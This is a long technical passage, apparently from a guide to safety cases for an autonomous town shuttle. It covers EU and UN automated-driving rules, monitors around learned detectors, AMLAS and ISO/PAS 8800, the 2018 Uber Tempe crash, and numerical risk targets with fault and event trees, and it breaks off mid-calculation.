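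The Machinery Regulation also requires an outside body to assess safety functions with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, even if the manufacturer follows harmonised standards. That phrase could be read to include or exclude a neural network that stops learning before delivery. The arm's manufacturer should settle this question with the assessment body early, because the answer determines which approval procedure applies.

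The EU's AI Act contains a similar presumption of conformity for high-risk AI systems. The Act's detailed requirements do not apply directly to type-approved vehicles, but the Commission has to take them into account when it writes new vehicle rules. For AI in other regulated products, the 2024 text set August 2027 as the date the requirements start to apply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay of up to a year, partly because the standards were late. Any safety case that relies on the Act should therefore record which version it used, when each duty begins and which standards the Official Journal listed at the time.

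### What the 2026 UN rules demand

The UN vehicle forum adopted its rules on automated driving on 24 June 2026, as Gardner reported in *UN automated driving regulation* (2026). They consist of UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. According to Inside Global Tech, the UN Regulation will be binding in the countries that apply it, and these countries will recognise each other's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation is a template that countries can choose to use. The objection period for the UN Regulation runs until the end of January 2027.

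The UN Regulation covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). An eight-seat shuttle with no standing room would normally count as a passenger car. The main demands of the two instruments are similar:

- **Management:** the manufacturer must run an audited safety management system that covers the vehicle's whole life.
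- **Driving:** the vehicle must obey traffic rules, avoid causing collisions and respond safely to failures and to the limits of its operational design domain.
- **Testing:** the manufacturer must use simulation, track tests and tests on real roads, and show that its simulations are credible.
- **Safety case:** the manufacturer must describe the system and its safety concept, and support its safety claims with arguments and evidence.
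- **Service:** the vehicle must record safety data, and the manufacturer must monitor its performance and report serious events.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US industry group, quoted some very broad clauses from the draft in its comments to the American road safety regulator. One states that the system's driving behaviour "shall not cause collisions". Another compares the system with a competent and careful human driver. The Alliance objected that no driving system can rule out every collision and that the draft gave no way to measure the human driver. Consumer Reports (2026), which generally wants stricter rules than the industry does, also considered the comparison insufficient without objective criteria.

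Guidance on the UN rules deals with part of this problem. One proposal calls for a root-cause analysis of collisions during a manufacturer's real-world testing or an authority's confirmatory tests. If the automated system contributed, the manufacturer must show before approval how it has addressed the cause. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises a British proposal under which manufacturers explain how they define and apply the comparison with a human driver. A manufacturer could use a model of a reference driver or compare particular kinds of behaviour. A later version, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, allows combinations of methods and does not presume that any one method is better.

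### Why a checklist isn't enough

The law requires the shuttle manufacturer's safety case to show that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk, so the approval authority has to judge whether the argument is convincing, not just use a checklist to confirm that all the required chapters are there. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, notes that the draft sets no single performance figure for manufacturers to meet. Two manufacturers could comply with the same clause through quite different arguments.

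A checklist that paired each requirement in the UN Regulation with its official assessment would also have gaps on both sides. In September 2026 the United Kingdom listed requirements with no specific assessment provision and assessment provisions with no matching requirement, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Compliance with traffic rules can't fill these gaps. A European Commission proposal would let manufacturers measure how thoroughly they have tested by operating environment, driving skills, scenario type and compliance with the rules of the road, but according to a footnote, none of these measures is enough alone.

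Arguing from compliance can also be circular. If compliance with the UN Regulation depends on a convincing argument that the vehicle is safe, the manufacturer can't then use compliance to argue that the vehicle is safe. The town's operator doesn't have this problem, because its own safety case covers the whole service. The operator can cite the manufacturer's approval as evidence about the vehicle if the approved conditions match the town's route, but it still needs its own evidence on the remote assistance centre, staff training and the street lights.

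The Alliance complains that the draft mixes demonstrating safety with demonstrating compliance, and wants the two clearly separated. Consumer Reports warns that a safety case without independent evaluation could become a "documentation exercise". It also worries that manufacturers could use a claim of overall safety to avoid binding standards. That worry and the Alliance's complaint are both reasons to keep the compliance evidence in its own branch of the claim tree. An assessor can then see whether the shuttle meets each legal requirement even if another part of the safety case is weak.

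The UN rules will also leave the operator with some hazards to handle alone. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom was still proposing definitions for different kinds of remote support in October 2026, and it suggested that the countries might develop new requirements for cases where a vehicle expects remote help and doesn't get it. R7, which deals with the remote assistance centre, will therefore also need a design argument.

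### Britain's safety principles

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 treats legality slightly differently. It requires a self-driving vehicle to be able to travel safely and legally without human control or monitoring. A vehicle travels "legally" if the risk that it will commit a traffic infraction is acceptably low, so a vehicle that occasionally breaks a rule can still meet the test. For R1, a British operator would need to estimate how often a shuttle might miss a temporary speed sign and argue that this is rare enough.

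The Act also requires the government to prepare a Statement of Safety Principles, and a draft appeared in 2026. Officials must consider the principles when deciding whether a vehicle qualifies as self-driving. The principles must aim for vehicles that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall. Testing a single vehicle can't show that the second aim is met, because even a shuttle that drives as well as a careful person could make the roads less safe if it regularly stopped where cyclists had to swerve around it. Principles this general give the operator a goal to argue toward, but they do not replace requirements such as R1 to R8.

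### How much safety does compliance show?

Critics of compliance arguments point out that a system can obey every rule and still be dangerous. Rule-makers may not have foreseen the hazard, or may have accepted a compromise between safety and cost. Traffic codes don't need to tell human drivers to stay stopped while a passenger's arm is caught in the door, because nearly all drivers would anyway.

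One argument for relying on compliance is that well-tested rules contain experience that a new company could not gather alone. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* describes traffic laws as the product of decades of refinement. In British rail, if a company has identified its hazards, correctly applied a suitable code to them and put the safety measures in place, the Office of Rail and Road will not normally ask for more evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. Without such codes, every company would have to prove again that familiar measures work.

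The reply is convincing when the new system could cause the same accident in the same way as the older ones. A pedestrian's injuries from a collision at 30 km/h are much the same whether a person or a computer is driving, so experience with speed limits applies to the shuttle. Experience with human eyesight is less useful. Learner drivers in Britain have to read a number plate from 20 metres away. Someone who can do that can usually see a pedestrian too, but a camera system might read every plate and still miss a person in a carnival costume. In a Consumer Reports survey, 59% of American adults strongly supported a "vision test" for automated vehicles. Such a test for the shuttle would have to use many kinds of pedestrians, in the conditions found on the route.

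For the same reason, a safety case can rely only so much on the new UN rules. They draw on years of work by regulators and engineers, but no fleet has yet operated under them for long. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA welcomed them as the beginning of an evolving framework rather than as "definitive validation" of the technology. The rules on monitoring and reporting should gradually supply the missing experience. Until then, approval under the UN Regulation would show that an authority had examined the shuttle and accepted the manufacturer's argument, but it would lack the long record of use that supports a mature railway code.

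## Arguing from design measures and operating procedures

The shuttle's door interlock does not follow the bus-door code, so the operator has to argue for it directly. A design argument links a hazard to a measure, and the measure to evidence that it works when the hazard arises. Here the hazard is that the shuttle drives off with a passenger's arm in the door, and the measure is the interlock.

The operator first shows that the interlock blocks every command to drive, including one that follows a remote approval. The operator then has to show that the door sensors detect a child's wrist or a thin bag strap. Engineers repeat the sensor tests in the conditions expected on the route, because tests on a clean door in a warm workshop prove little about a door with ice in its seal. A self-check each morning supports the claim that the interlock still works after two winters. The interlock may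 also create a hazard, since a faulty sensor could strand a shuttle in the middle of a junction.

Hawkins and colleagues separate the claim that a mitigation is in place from the claim that it is sufficient. Drawings and installation records are enough to show that an interlock is in place, but showing that it is sufficient requires evidence of how it performs.

### The order of preference

Safety engineers prefer to remove a hazard. If they can't, they add a technical safeguard, and they rely on people only for the remaining risk. European machinery law sets a similar order.

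Suppose the hazard is a shuttle hitting someone in the Saturday market. The operator could remove the hazard by sending the shuttles down another street on market days. If the town wants a stop at the market, the shuttles could drive at walking pace with an emergency brake that reacts to any solid object. The last option is to have a steward walk in front.

A shuttle on another street can't hit anyone in the market, however badly its detector performs. An emergency brake can fail, but engineers can test it thousands of times, whereas a steward may be bored, ill or looking the other way. Applying this order of preference still takes judgement, because the other street might pass a school. People also cope with events that no designer foresaw, such as a passenger having a seizure. Many hazards will therefore need more than one kind of measure, and the hazard record should explain why the operator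 didn't use a kind higher in the order.

### Restricted conditions and redundant sensors

The operational design domain already keeps the shuttles away from many hazards. The operator can also define a smaller domain for use after a fault, which Hawkins and colleagues call a reduced operating domain. They give the example of a passenger shuttle whose long-range sensors have failed. It continues to a safe location at a speed low enough for its short-range sensors to suffice. A vehicle can also keep its full domain but give up some functions. For example, a car might keep steering within its lane and hand everything else to the driver. The town's shuttles have no driver, so they will mostly have to slow down or stop.

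A restriction protects people only if the shuttle can detect when it applies. Hawkins and colleagues also describe a shuttle whose cameras give wrong distances to the footpath in strong, low sunlight. The operator could use a clock and a map to work out when the sun will be low and ahead, so a restriction for those times is fairly easy to enforce. A restriction for rain is harder to enforce because rain can start at any time.

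Alternatively, the shuttle could use a second sensor that doesn't depend on sunlight, such as lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A second camera would be dazzled along with the first. *The Safety of Autonomy* argues that established principles, such as eliminating single points of failure, still apply to autonomous systems. But if the camera and the lidar both feed the same learned detector, the detector is still a single point of failure. The operator also needs an estimate of how often one cause would make both sensors fail, which belongs in the quantitative analysis.

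### A simple monitor around a learned component

Engineers often place a simple monitor around a complex function whose safety is hard to show. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg et al., 2025) applies this pattern to a learned component that estimates how much charge a car battery holds. A wrong estimate could lead to overcharging and, in extreme cases, a runaway rise in temperature. A conventional monitor therefore checks the battery's voltage and temperature, and can block the estimate. The monitor provides much less information about the battery than the learned component does, but it is simple enough to develop to a high standard.

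In this pattern, the monitor must be able to step in for every way the complex component can fail. Otherwise, some of the safety requirements still apply to the complex component.

For the shuttle, the monitor could be a conventional program that brakes whenever the lidar detects a solid object within stopping distance on the planned path. It doesn't need to tell a child from a litter bin. The monitor would brake if the learned detector missed someone standing in the road, but not for someone on the kerb who is about to cross, because they aren't on the path yet. Meeting R2, the requirement on giving way at crossings, therefore still depends partly on the learned detector, which needs its own evidence.

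*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes a more general monitor for learned components that produce wrong outputs without an error signal. Engineers write the limits of acceptable behaviour as formal rules. The monitor checks the outputs against these rules and triggers a safe state if one is violated. As with formal traffic rules, the monitor can catch only failures that are detectable from its inputs and break one of its rules.

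False alarms are the other difficulty. If the monitor brakes for every cloud of spray, passengers will fall and the engineers will be tempted to delay or weaken its response. The safety case should report how often the monitor brakes unnecessarily, and any change to reduce that rate should go back through the hazard analysis.

### The fallback stop

When a monitor detects a failure, the system must respond safely. For a shuttle this usually means stopping, but stopping on a level crossing could be worse than driving on. The operator has to choose stopping places in advance and decide what the shuttle does when it can't reach one.

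The fallback must also survive the fault that triggers it. If the main computer fails, it can't plan a route to a stopping place. The designers could have the main computer send a short stopping path to a separate brake controller several times a second while it is working, so that the controller always holds a recent one. To test this, engineers cut the main computer's power at different points on a track and check where the shuttle stops. The tests should include bends and slopes, and a case where a dummy is moved onto the stored path after the computer has failed. If the brake controller has no sensors, the shuttle will hit the dummy, and the designers must either accept that risk in the safety argument or add a sensor.

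### Why integrity levels fit learned components poorly

The hazard of missing a pedestrian received integrity level D, which requires the most rigour. For software at that level, ISO 26262 recommends techniques including design reviews, coding rules and tests that exercise every branch of the program.

Branch testing works because programmers express many decisions as branches. A typical neural network runs nearly the same arithmetic on every image, so a few images can exercise all of its code. Its mistakes are in millions of learned numbers, which branch testing doesn't examine. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from a British engineering institution, concludes that AI methods differ so much from the recommended ones that alternative safety arguments are needed.

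One way to use integrity levels despite this gap is to assign the demanding level to the monitor. ISO 26262 allows engineers to divide a level D requirement between sufficiently independent elements. They could assign level D to the lidar monitor and ordinary quality management to the detector, but only for failures that the monitor covers. Another way is to write new recommendations for AI. Guidance from the British Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) sets objectives for autonomous systems and varies the techniques with the system's criticality. One objective is that "operational inputs inconsistent with training inputs are tolerated". For the shuttle, these inputs would include a person in a carnival costume if the training data contained no such costumes.

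### What AMLAS asks for

Engineers at the University of York developed AMLAS, a method for building the safety case of a machine-learned component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method's six stages, which cover the component's role in the system, its requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence for one part of the argument.

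Their main example is a detector for stop signs. They derive three requirements from the vehicle's need to stop safely. The detector must find any stop sign on the planned path in 95% of frames within 80 metres, report a false sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. The second stage turns these into a target developers can test. The detector must reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score that reflects missed, false and badly placed detections. It must also reach that score in several grades of rain, fog, glare and darkness.

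A similar requirement for pedestrians should apply the limit to each person, with separate results for children, wheelchair users and people under umbrellas. If the operator pooled all frames, a detector that always found 19 people and never found the twentieth would score 95%.

In the data stage, the developers argue that their data are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. The data in the example contained too few images of heavy rain, so the team added synthetic ones. The shuttle's developers could do the same, but would have to show that the artificial rain resembles real drops on the camera lens. People independent of the developers verify the model using separate data that over-represent difficult cases. After deployment, they repeat the tests on the vehicle's own computer, because compressing the model to fit on that computer can make it worse.

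Once the system is in service, online monitoring checks the component's performance while it runs, and offline monitoring checks whether the requirements are still the right ones. A prostate cancer system assessed with AMLAS turned out to have a hazard that the original analysis had missed, in which the software correctly reported cancer but marked too little of the tissue.

A separate team has applied AMLAS to automatic emergency braking for pedestrians, which is close to the shuttle's problem. However, Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet know how to define precise safety metrics or justify the data requirements on safety grounds. AMLAS gives the operator a sound structure for the argument, but the operator still has to justify a figure such as 95%.

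### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

Engineers use ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, alongside ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. As Skoglund and colleagues explain, ISO/PAS 8800 covers the trained model and the AI system around it, while ISO 26262 still covers conventional parts, even those inside the AI system. A program that resizes camera images before they reach the shuttle's detector would therefore fall under ISO 26262.

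In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the work begins with the assurance argument and the AI safety requirements, then moves to data management and model development. If the model can't meet a requirement, the engineers go back to the vehicle's design. For the shuttle, they might lower the speed limit at dusk instead of training the detector for another six months.

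The specification doesn't provide the targets. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that the specification assumes someone has already divided the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for each component, which is often the hardest step. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for language models in vehicles. This doesn't affect the shuttle's pedestrian detector, but it would matter if the manufacturer let a language model influence the steering.

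### Evidence that people can do their part

An operating procedure needs evidence that it works, just as a design measure such as a brake does. The operator has to show that staff can finish the task in the time available, that they are trained and alert, and that someone measures how well they do it.

The response time runs from the alarm to the right action, so it includes working out what is going on. Hawkins and colleagues cite a finding that drivers needed around 35 seconds to steer an automated car steadily after taking over. A shuttle at 28 km/h covers about 270 metres in that time. The safety case can therefore rely on a remote assistant to arrange a replacement bus, but not to save a pedestrian in front of the shuttle.

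People struggle to stay alert when watching a system that rarely needs them, and they lose skills they seldom use. The remote assistance centre should therefore give its staff regular work and frequent drills instead of asking them to watch 20 video feeds. Drills should include shuttles that look wrong but are behaving correctly, because an assistant who misunderstands the situation could override a safe action. The procedure must also make clear who is in control at each moment.

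The operator can measure performance by placing unannounced test calls and logging the answering time and whether the assistant did the right thing. The report should show the slowest calls as well as the average, because an average of 12 seconds may include a few calls that took a minute. It should also state what the operator will do if the results get worse, such as taking shuttles out of service until more staff arrive.

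### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, with one human operator on board to watch the road and intervene. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash.

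The car had a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and it detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. But the software had two problems that more sensors would not have fixed. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions and so failed to predict that she was crossing. It also did not account for pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk.

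The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. To avoid braking for false alarms, Uber had programmed it to hold back emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The software did not alert the operator when that second began. When the second ended, the car was about 3.5 metres from the point of impact. The software then sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown, because its design allowed hard braking only if it could still prevent a crash.

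When the software detected the emergency, the car was travelling at 43 mph (70 km/h) and was about 22 metres from the woman. Had it braked fully at that moment, without the delay, it would have hit her at roughly 20 mph (32 km/h) instead of 39 mph (63 km/h). This estimate allows 0.3 seconds for the brakes to take hold and uses the 0.92 g of braking that police determined the car could achieve on that road. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference.

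Uber relied on the operator to compensate for these weaknesses. She was streaming a television show on her phone and spent about a third of the drive looking down. She looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors.

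The procedure was feasible in one sense, since the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The operator in the car had also received training. But Uber had no good evidence that its operators stayed attentive. Although a camera recorded her face throughout the drive, the company did not make proper use of such tools. Uber also had reason to expect the hazard, because its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and operators had reported people crossing away from crosswalks.

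After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency so that the factory braking system could stay on. It also changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions, phased out the one-second delay and let the car brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash. The order of preference would have ranked these technical safeguards above reliance on the operator.

### Working through the heavy-rain requirement

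Uber's rules also excluded testing in heavy rain. The software prevented the car from driving itself outside the mapped route, but it left the weather limit to the operator. The shuttles have no operator on board, so they have to recognise heavy rain themselves. The shuttle team might divide the 60 seconds that R4 allows for a safe stop like this:

| Step | Time allowed | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
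| Detect rain above the limit | 10 s | Artificial-rain tests against a calibrated gauge |
| Choose a stopping place and send the alert | 2 s | Simulated runs from every point on the route |
| Slow from 28 to 10 km/h | 5 s | Wet-track tests with full and empty shuttles |
| Drive to the stopping place | Up to 30 s | Tests with dummies in artificial rain |
| Make the final stop | 3 s | Wet-track tests |
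| Reserve | 10 s | Logs of delays on the route |

The first step needs a measurement the shuttle can make. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car that uses its automatic wipers' rain sensor. The wipers switch to their fast setting at a lower rain intensity than the car's permitted limit, so the car detects the limit early. The shuttle could do the same, but a cloudburst might pass both thresholds within seconds, so the budget still needs the full ten seconds. A leaf could also cover the sensor and cause a false dry reading. Each shuttle should therefore compare its reading with those of nearby shuttles and treat a large difference as heavy rain.

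Slowing down helps even before the shuttle stops. With a reaction time of half a second and wet-road braking of 3 m/s², it needs about 14 metres to stop from 28 km/h but less than 3 metres from 10 km/h. At the lower speed, the detector only has to find people close to the shuttle, which is easier to demonstrate in rain.

The budget also determines how far apart the stopping places can be. If the shuttle brakes at a gentle 1 m/s², it can reach a place up to about 113 metres ahead once it starts to slow. It can't stop gently at a place less than 30 metres ahead, so it must continue to the next one. The places must therefore be at most about 83 metres apart. If the route includes a 150-metre bridge with nowhere to stop, the shuttle should wait before it as soon as rain begins.

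R4 may also conflict with R2. Someone with a walking frame could take 20 seconds to cross in front of the shuttle, which is more than the reserve. The operator could reword R4 so that the clock pauses while the shuttle is stopped for a pedestrian.

The shuttle can stop without the remote assistant, who is needed afterwards to reassure the passengers and arrange other transport. If all 20 shuttles are in service when a storm arrives, they may all send an alert within a minute or two. With three assistants and four minutes per call, the last passengers would wait 24 minutes, although R7 requires an answer within 30 seconds. Tests of single calls would miss this problem. An automatic announcement could tell passengers what is happening, but it wouldn't satisfy R7. The operator would have to bring in more staff when the forecast is bad or suspend the service before the storm arrives. A drill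 with 20 simultaneous alerts would show whether the plan works.

The shuttles also need rules for restarting. If they restarted at every brief lull, they would keep stopping and starting. Hawkins and colleagues recommend a cautious delay when readings hover around a limit. A shuttle could wait until the rain has stayed well below the limit for ten minutes, then test its sensors, request approval and check its path again before moving. The engineers can replay rain records from past storms to see how often the shuttle would have restarted too early.

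### Does the argument show more than effort?

Critics can object that a design argument lists everything the engineers did without showing that it was enough. Uber could have made a respectable list with a trained operator, a camera facing that operator, three kinds of sensors and automatic braking. In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of safety cases that merely collect the documents required by standards. They want engineers to develop the argument together with the system, and warn that if engineers gather evidence before developing the argument, the evidence can determine what the argument claims.

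The objection is fair when the evidence was almost certain to turn out well. A certificate that staff attended a course is weak evidence because nearly everyone who attends gets one. A drill that assistants can fail is stronger evidence, especially if the operator set the pass mark beforehand and reports the failures.

Testing with deliberate faults provides even better evidence. Skoglund and colleagues fed disturbed sensor signals to their battery estimator to see how it failed. The shuttle team could cover the rain sensor, smear the camera lens, cut the radio link or tell an assistant to ignore an alert, then check whether the remaining measures protect people. If covering one sensor lets a shuttle drive on through a storm, the design isn't sufficient. Independent testers should choose some of the faults, because the designers are likely to choose ones they have already thought about.

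Such tests can justify R4 and R5, which describe what the shuttle must do in a particular situation, but they can't show by themselves that the fleet meets R3, the limit on pedestrian injuries. Every measure will fail sometimes, so the operator needs a numerical estimate to show that the failures are rare enough.

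## Setting a risk target and estimating a hazard in numbers

R3, the limit on pedestrian injuries, still needs a number. Setting this target means judging how much harm people should have to tolerate. The operator then compares the target with its estimate, a prediction that evidence can support or refute. The operator should set the target before making the estimate, or it may be tempted to pick a target that the estimate already meets.

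The car industry's integrity levels don't provide a risk target. As *Risk Management Core* (2023) points out, ISO 26262 states neither the acceptance criteria behind its levels nor how much each level must reduce the risk. The operator therefore can't convert the level D it assigned to a missed pedestrian into injuries per hour.

### Four principles for choosing a target

British law expects companies to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. A company may reject a safety measure only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose fitting an extra lidar to all 20 shuttles costs €100,000 in total and would prevent an expected 0.05 serious injuries over ten years. That is €2 million per injury prevented, and an operator that refused would have to show that this cost is grossly disproportionate. The principle suits AI in one way, because it obliges companies to adopt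 better methods as they appear. However, the best detector on the market may still miss too many people, so engineers combine the principle with an upper limit on risk that no cost argument can override. Costs and benefits are also hard to compare when nobody knows how much a measure improves a learned component.

French practice requires a new transport system to be at least as safe overall as comparable existing ones. For the shuttles, the obvious comparison is a minibus with a driver. But many AI systems do something no earlier machine did, which makes a comparable system hard to find. An overall comparison can also hide an increased risk to one group. Shuttles that injured fewer people in total but more wheelchair users would still pass. DGITM's *Safety demonstration of automated road transport systems* (2022), a guide from the French transport ministry, therefore adds separate analyses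 of particular scenarios and groups, such as night driving and people with reduced mobility.

The principle of minimum endogenous mortality starts from the death rate of older children, the age group least likely to die. The railway standard EN 50126 has illustrated it with a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, or one in 5,000. A single technical system may add up to a twentieth of that rate, which is 10⁻⁵, or one in 100,000. If 20,000 people regularly walk near the shuttle route, this limit would allow one death every five years, which few town councils would accept from 20 shuttles. The principle limits the risk to each person but not the number of people at risk. The one-twentieth share also assumes that people encounter a limited number of such systems, which becomes less realistic as AI spreads to more products.

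A positive risk balance means that automated vehicles cause less harm than human drivers. In 2017, a German government ethics commission made this a condition for licensing them. The result depends on which drivers the comparison uses, because the average includes drunk and tired ones. Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, describe further problems with the data. Crashes that match a vehicle's operational design domain are hard to select, databases record severity in different ways, and the worst crashes are rare. For AI, each retraining can also make the comparison out of date.

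### A number for the shuttles

The 2022 EU regulation lets manufacturers set their own acceptance criteria, but the European Commission requires them to take account of accident data, careful human driving and the state of the art. A footnote suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death per ten million hours, based on accidents with buses, coaches, lorries and cars. Ciuffo and colleagues stress that this is only an example and doesn't reflect how well careful drivers perform. A manufacturer could derive a more suitable figure for its own service, and Ciuffo and colleagues suggest that tightening the criterion over time may be good practice.

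The choice of unit also affects how strict a target is. At an average of 15 km/h, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour equals 6.7 deaths per billion kilometres, while for a coach averaging 90 km/h it equals only 1.1. A per-hour target therefore allows slow vehicles more deaths per kilometre. The operator could justify this by arguing that a pedestrian's risk depends on how long the shuttles spend on the street.

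Suppose the operator and the town agree on a target of 10⁻⁷ serious injuries to pedestrians per operating hour, counting deaths as serious injuries. This figure is invented, like the other shuttle figures. If the fleet operates for 60,000 hours a year, the target allows one such injury about every 167 years. This is stricter for pedestrians than the Commission's example, because serious injuries are far more common than deaths.

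### The European rail design targets

European rail law sets two targets that limit the rate of equipment failures rather than injuries. The Office of Rail and Road explains how they apply in Britain. If a failure could lead directly to an accident that typically affects many people and kills several, it may occur at most 10⁻⁹ times per operating hour. If the accident would typically affect very few people and kill at least one, the limit is 10⁻⁷. A company that shows that it meets the relevant limit doesn't have to reduce the risk further.

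*Guideline for the application of harmonised design targets (CSM-DT) for technical systems* (Jovicic, 2017) takes "very few" to mean typically no more than five people. If the shuttle operator borrowed the scheme, the 10⁻⁷ target would apply to a door interlock fault that could let a shuttle drag a passenger along. A steering fault that could send a full shuttle off a bridge would endanger eight people, so 10⁻⁹ would be the more cautious choice.

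The targets apply only to electrical, electronic and programmable systems, and only when a company chooses to estimate the risk in numbers. The Office of Rail and Road excludes purely mechanical systems and does not allow companies to use the figures as overall targets for the railway. Jovicic adds that the targets do not cover failures that can injure but not kill, or mistakes by operating and maintenance staff. If another safeguard could still prevent the accident, engineers account for its effect when they derive the requirement for the equipment.

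The most important restriction for AI is that the numerical demonstration covers only random hardware failures, as it does in the machinery standards. Companies control software faults and other systematic failures through the development process, using safety integrity level 4, the strictest, for the 10⁻⁹ target and level 2 for the 10⁻⁷ target. The manufacturer could therefore prove that the detector's computer fails less than once in ten million hours without learning how often the detector misses people.

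*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) adopts aerospace's limit of 10⁻⁹ per operating hour for a learned emergency-braking system. The limit is strict, but its use in aviation doesn't justify using it on a street. The rail scheme would apply a looser limit of 10⁻⁷ to an accident that endangers a single pedestrian.

### A frequency budget for each class of harm

Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, propose to limit outcomes instead of failures. Their norm divides harm into classes, such as light injuries, severe injuries and deaths, and gives each class a maximum frequency. Engineers then sort all possible incidents into types and set a limit for each type. One type can contribute to several classes, since the same kind of collision may bruise one person and kill another. For each class, the contributions must stay within the budget:

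f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ ≤ budget for the class

Here f₁ is how often the first type of incident causes that class of harm, and so on for all n types. For collisions between shuttles and pedestrians, the operator's budget could look like this:

| Type of collision | Limit per hour | Serious injuries per hour | Light injuries per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 km/h | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ (1% of collisions) | 5 × 10⁻⁷ (50%) |
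| 10 to 30 km/h | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 8 × 10⁻⁸ (20%) | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ (70%) |
| Total | | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Budget | | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* recommends reserving part of the acceptable risk for each hazard early on. This split is provisional, but the paper notes that even approximate numbers often lead to more consistent decisions than purely qualitative analysis.

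The main advantage of setting risk limits by incident type is completeness. Engineers can't list every hazardous situation on a street, but they can define the types so that every possible incident belongs to exactly one. However, a limit on fast collisions doesn't identify what might cause them. Engineers still have to search for causes when they design the vehicle, and that search is as open-ended as before.

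Warg and colleagues count all causes towards the same budget, whether a sensor breaks, a programmer makes a mistake or the detector performs badly in rain. The rail standards put no number on software faults. The disagreement is partly about what the probability of a software fault means. A trained detector repeats its mistakes, so the probability of a miss depends mainly on how often the detector meets scenes in the town that it gets wrong. The miss rate therefore depends on both the detector and the town, and it may rise when people put on dark winter coats. For R3, Warg and colleagues' approach is better, because an estimate that covered only broken hardware would leave out the pedestrians the detector misses.

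Warg and colleagues expect some people to object to a document that states how many people a vehicle may kill or injure. They reply that current standards make similar allowances implicitly. An explicit budget also makes unfair allocations easier to notice. For example, children might be harder to avoid than adults, so a design could meet a low limit on deaths and still kill only children. The shuttle operator could prevent this with a separate limit for children.

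### Fault trees and event trees

To check whether the shuttles stay within the budget, the operator needs a model of how failures lead to injuries. A fault tree starts with an unwanted event and works back to its causes. Where several failures must all occur, engineers draw an AND gate. Where any one of them is enough, they draw an OR gate. For two failures A and B, the probabilities are:

- AND: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)
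- OR: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

If the failures are independent, P(B given A) equals P(B), so the engineers can multiply P(A) by P(B). For rare failures, the last term of the OR formula is usually small enough to ignore.

Suppose the unwanted event is that a shuttle doesn't stop for a pedestrian in its path. This can happen if the learned detector misses the person and the backup stop also fails. The backup is the conventional monitor that brakes when its lidar finds a solid object on the path. It fails if the lidar is faulty (probability 6 × 10⁻⁴) or the monitor's computer doesn't act (probability 4 × 10⁻⁴), so its total probability of failure is 10⁻³.

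The brakes need a separate branch directly below the unwanted event, because if they fail, the shuttle can't stop even when the detector and the backup both work. If the engineers counted brake failure only as a fault of the backup, they would multiply its probability by the detector's miss rate and greatly underestimate how much it adds to the risk.

A backup can also break long before anyone needs it. If hidden faults arise at a rate of λ per hour and engineers test the backup every T hours, the average probability that it is broken is about λT/2. With one hidden fault per 100,000 hours, this probability is about 1.3 × 10⁻³ if engineers test monthly (every 250 operating hours) and 4 × 10⁻⁵ if they test every morning (about every eight operating hours).

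An event tree starts with an event and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether the safeguard works. To find how often an outcome occurs, engineers multiply the frequency of the starting event by the probability of each branch leading to that outcome. Each probability must be conditional on the earlier branches. For example, if a backup follows a detector, engineers need the probability that the backup fails when the detector has already missed someone, which may be much higher than the backup's average failure rate.

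### The pedestrian calculation

For R3, the starting event is a dangerous encounter, in which the shuttle will hit a pedestrian unless it reacts. The operator assumes 0.2 dangerous encounters per operating hour. The rate depends partly on how the shuttle drives, since one that slows down beside parked vans will have fewer.

The detector misses the person in one encounter out of 10,000. This is the rate per encounter, not per image, so it already allows for several failed attempts in a row. The backup fails once in 1,000 times, and one collision in five causes a serious injury. If the two safeguards fail independently, the event tree gives:

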